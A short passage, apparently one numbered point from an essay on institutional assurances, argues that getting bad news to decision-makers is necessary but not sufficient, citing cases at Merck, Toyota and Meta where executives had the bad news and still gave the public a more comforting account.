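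7. Getting bad news to the people who decide is probably necessary. In all three cases where it didn't reach them, the assurance turned out to be wrong. But it is the condition most clearly insufficient by itself, since executives at Merck, Toyota and Meta had the bad news and gave the public a more comforting account. Whether better internal reporting would make assurances more reliable, without any change in who can act on the reports, is unproven.
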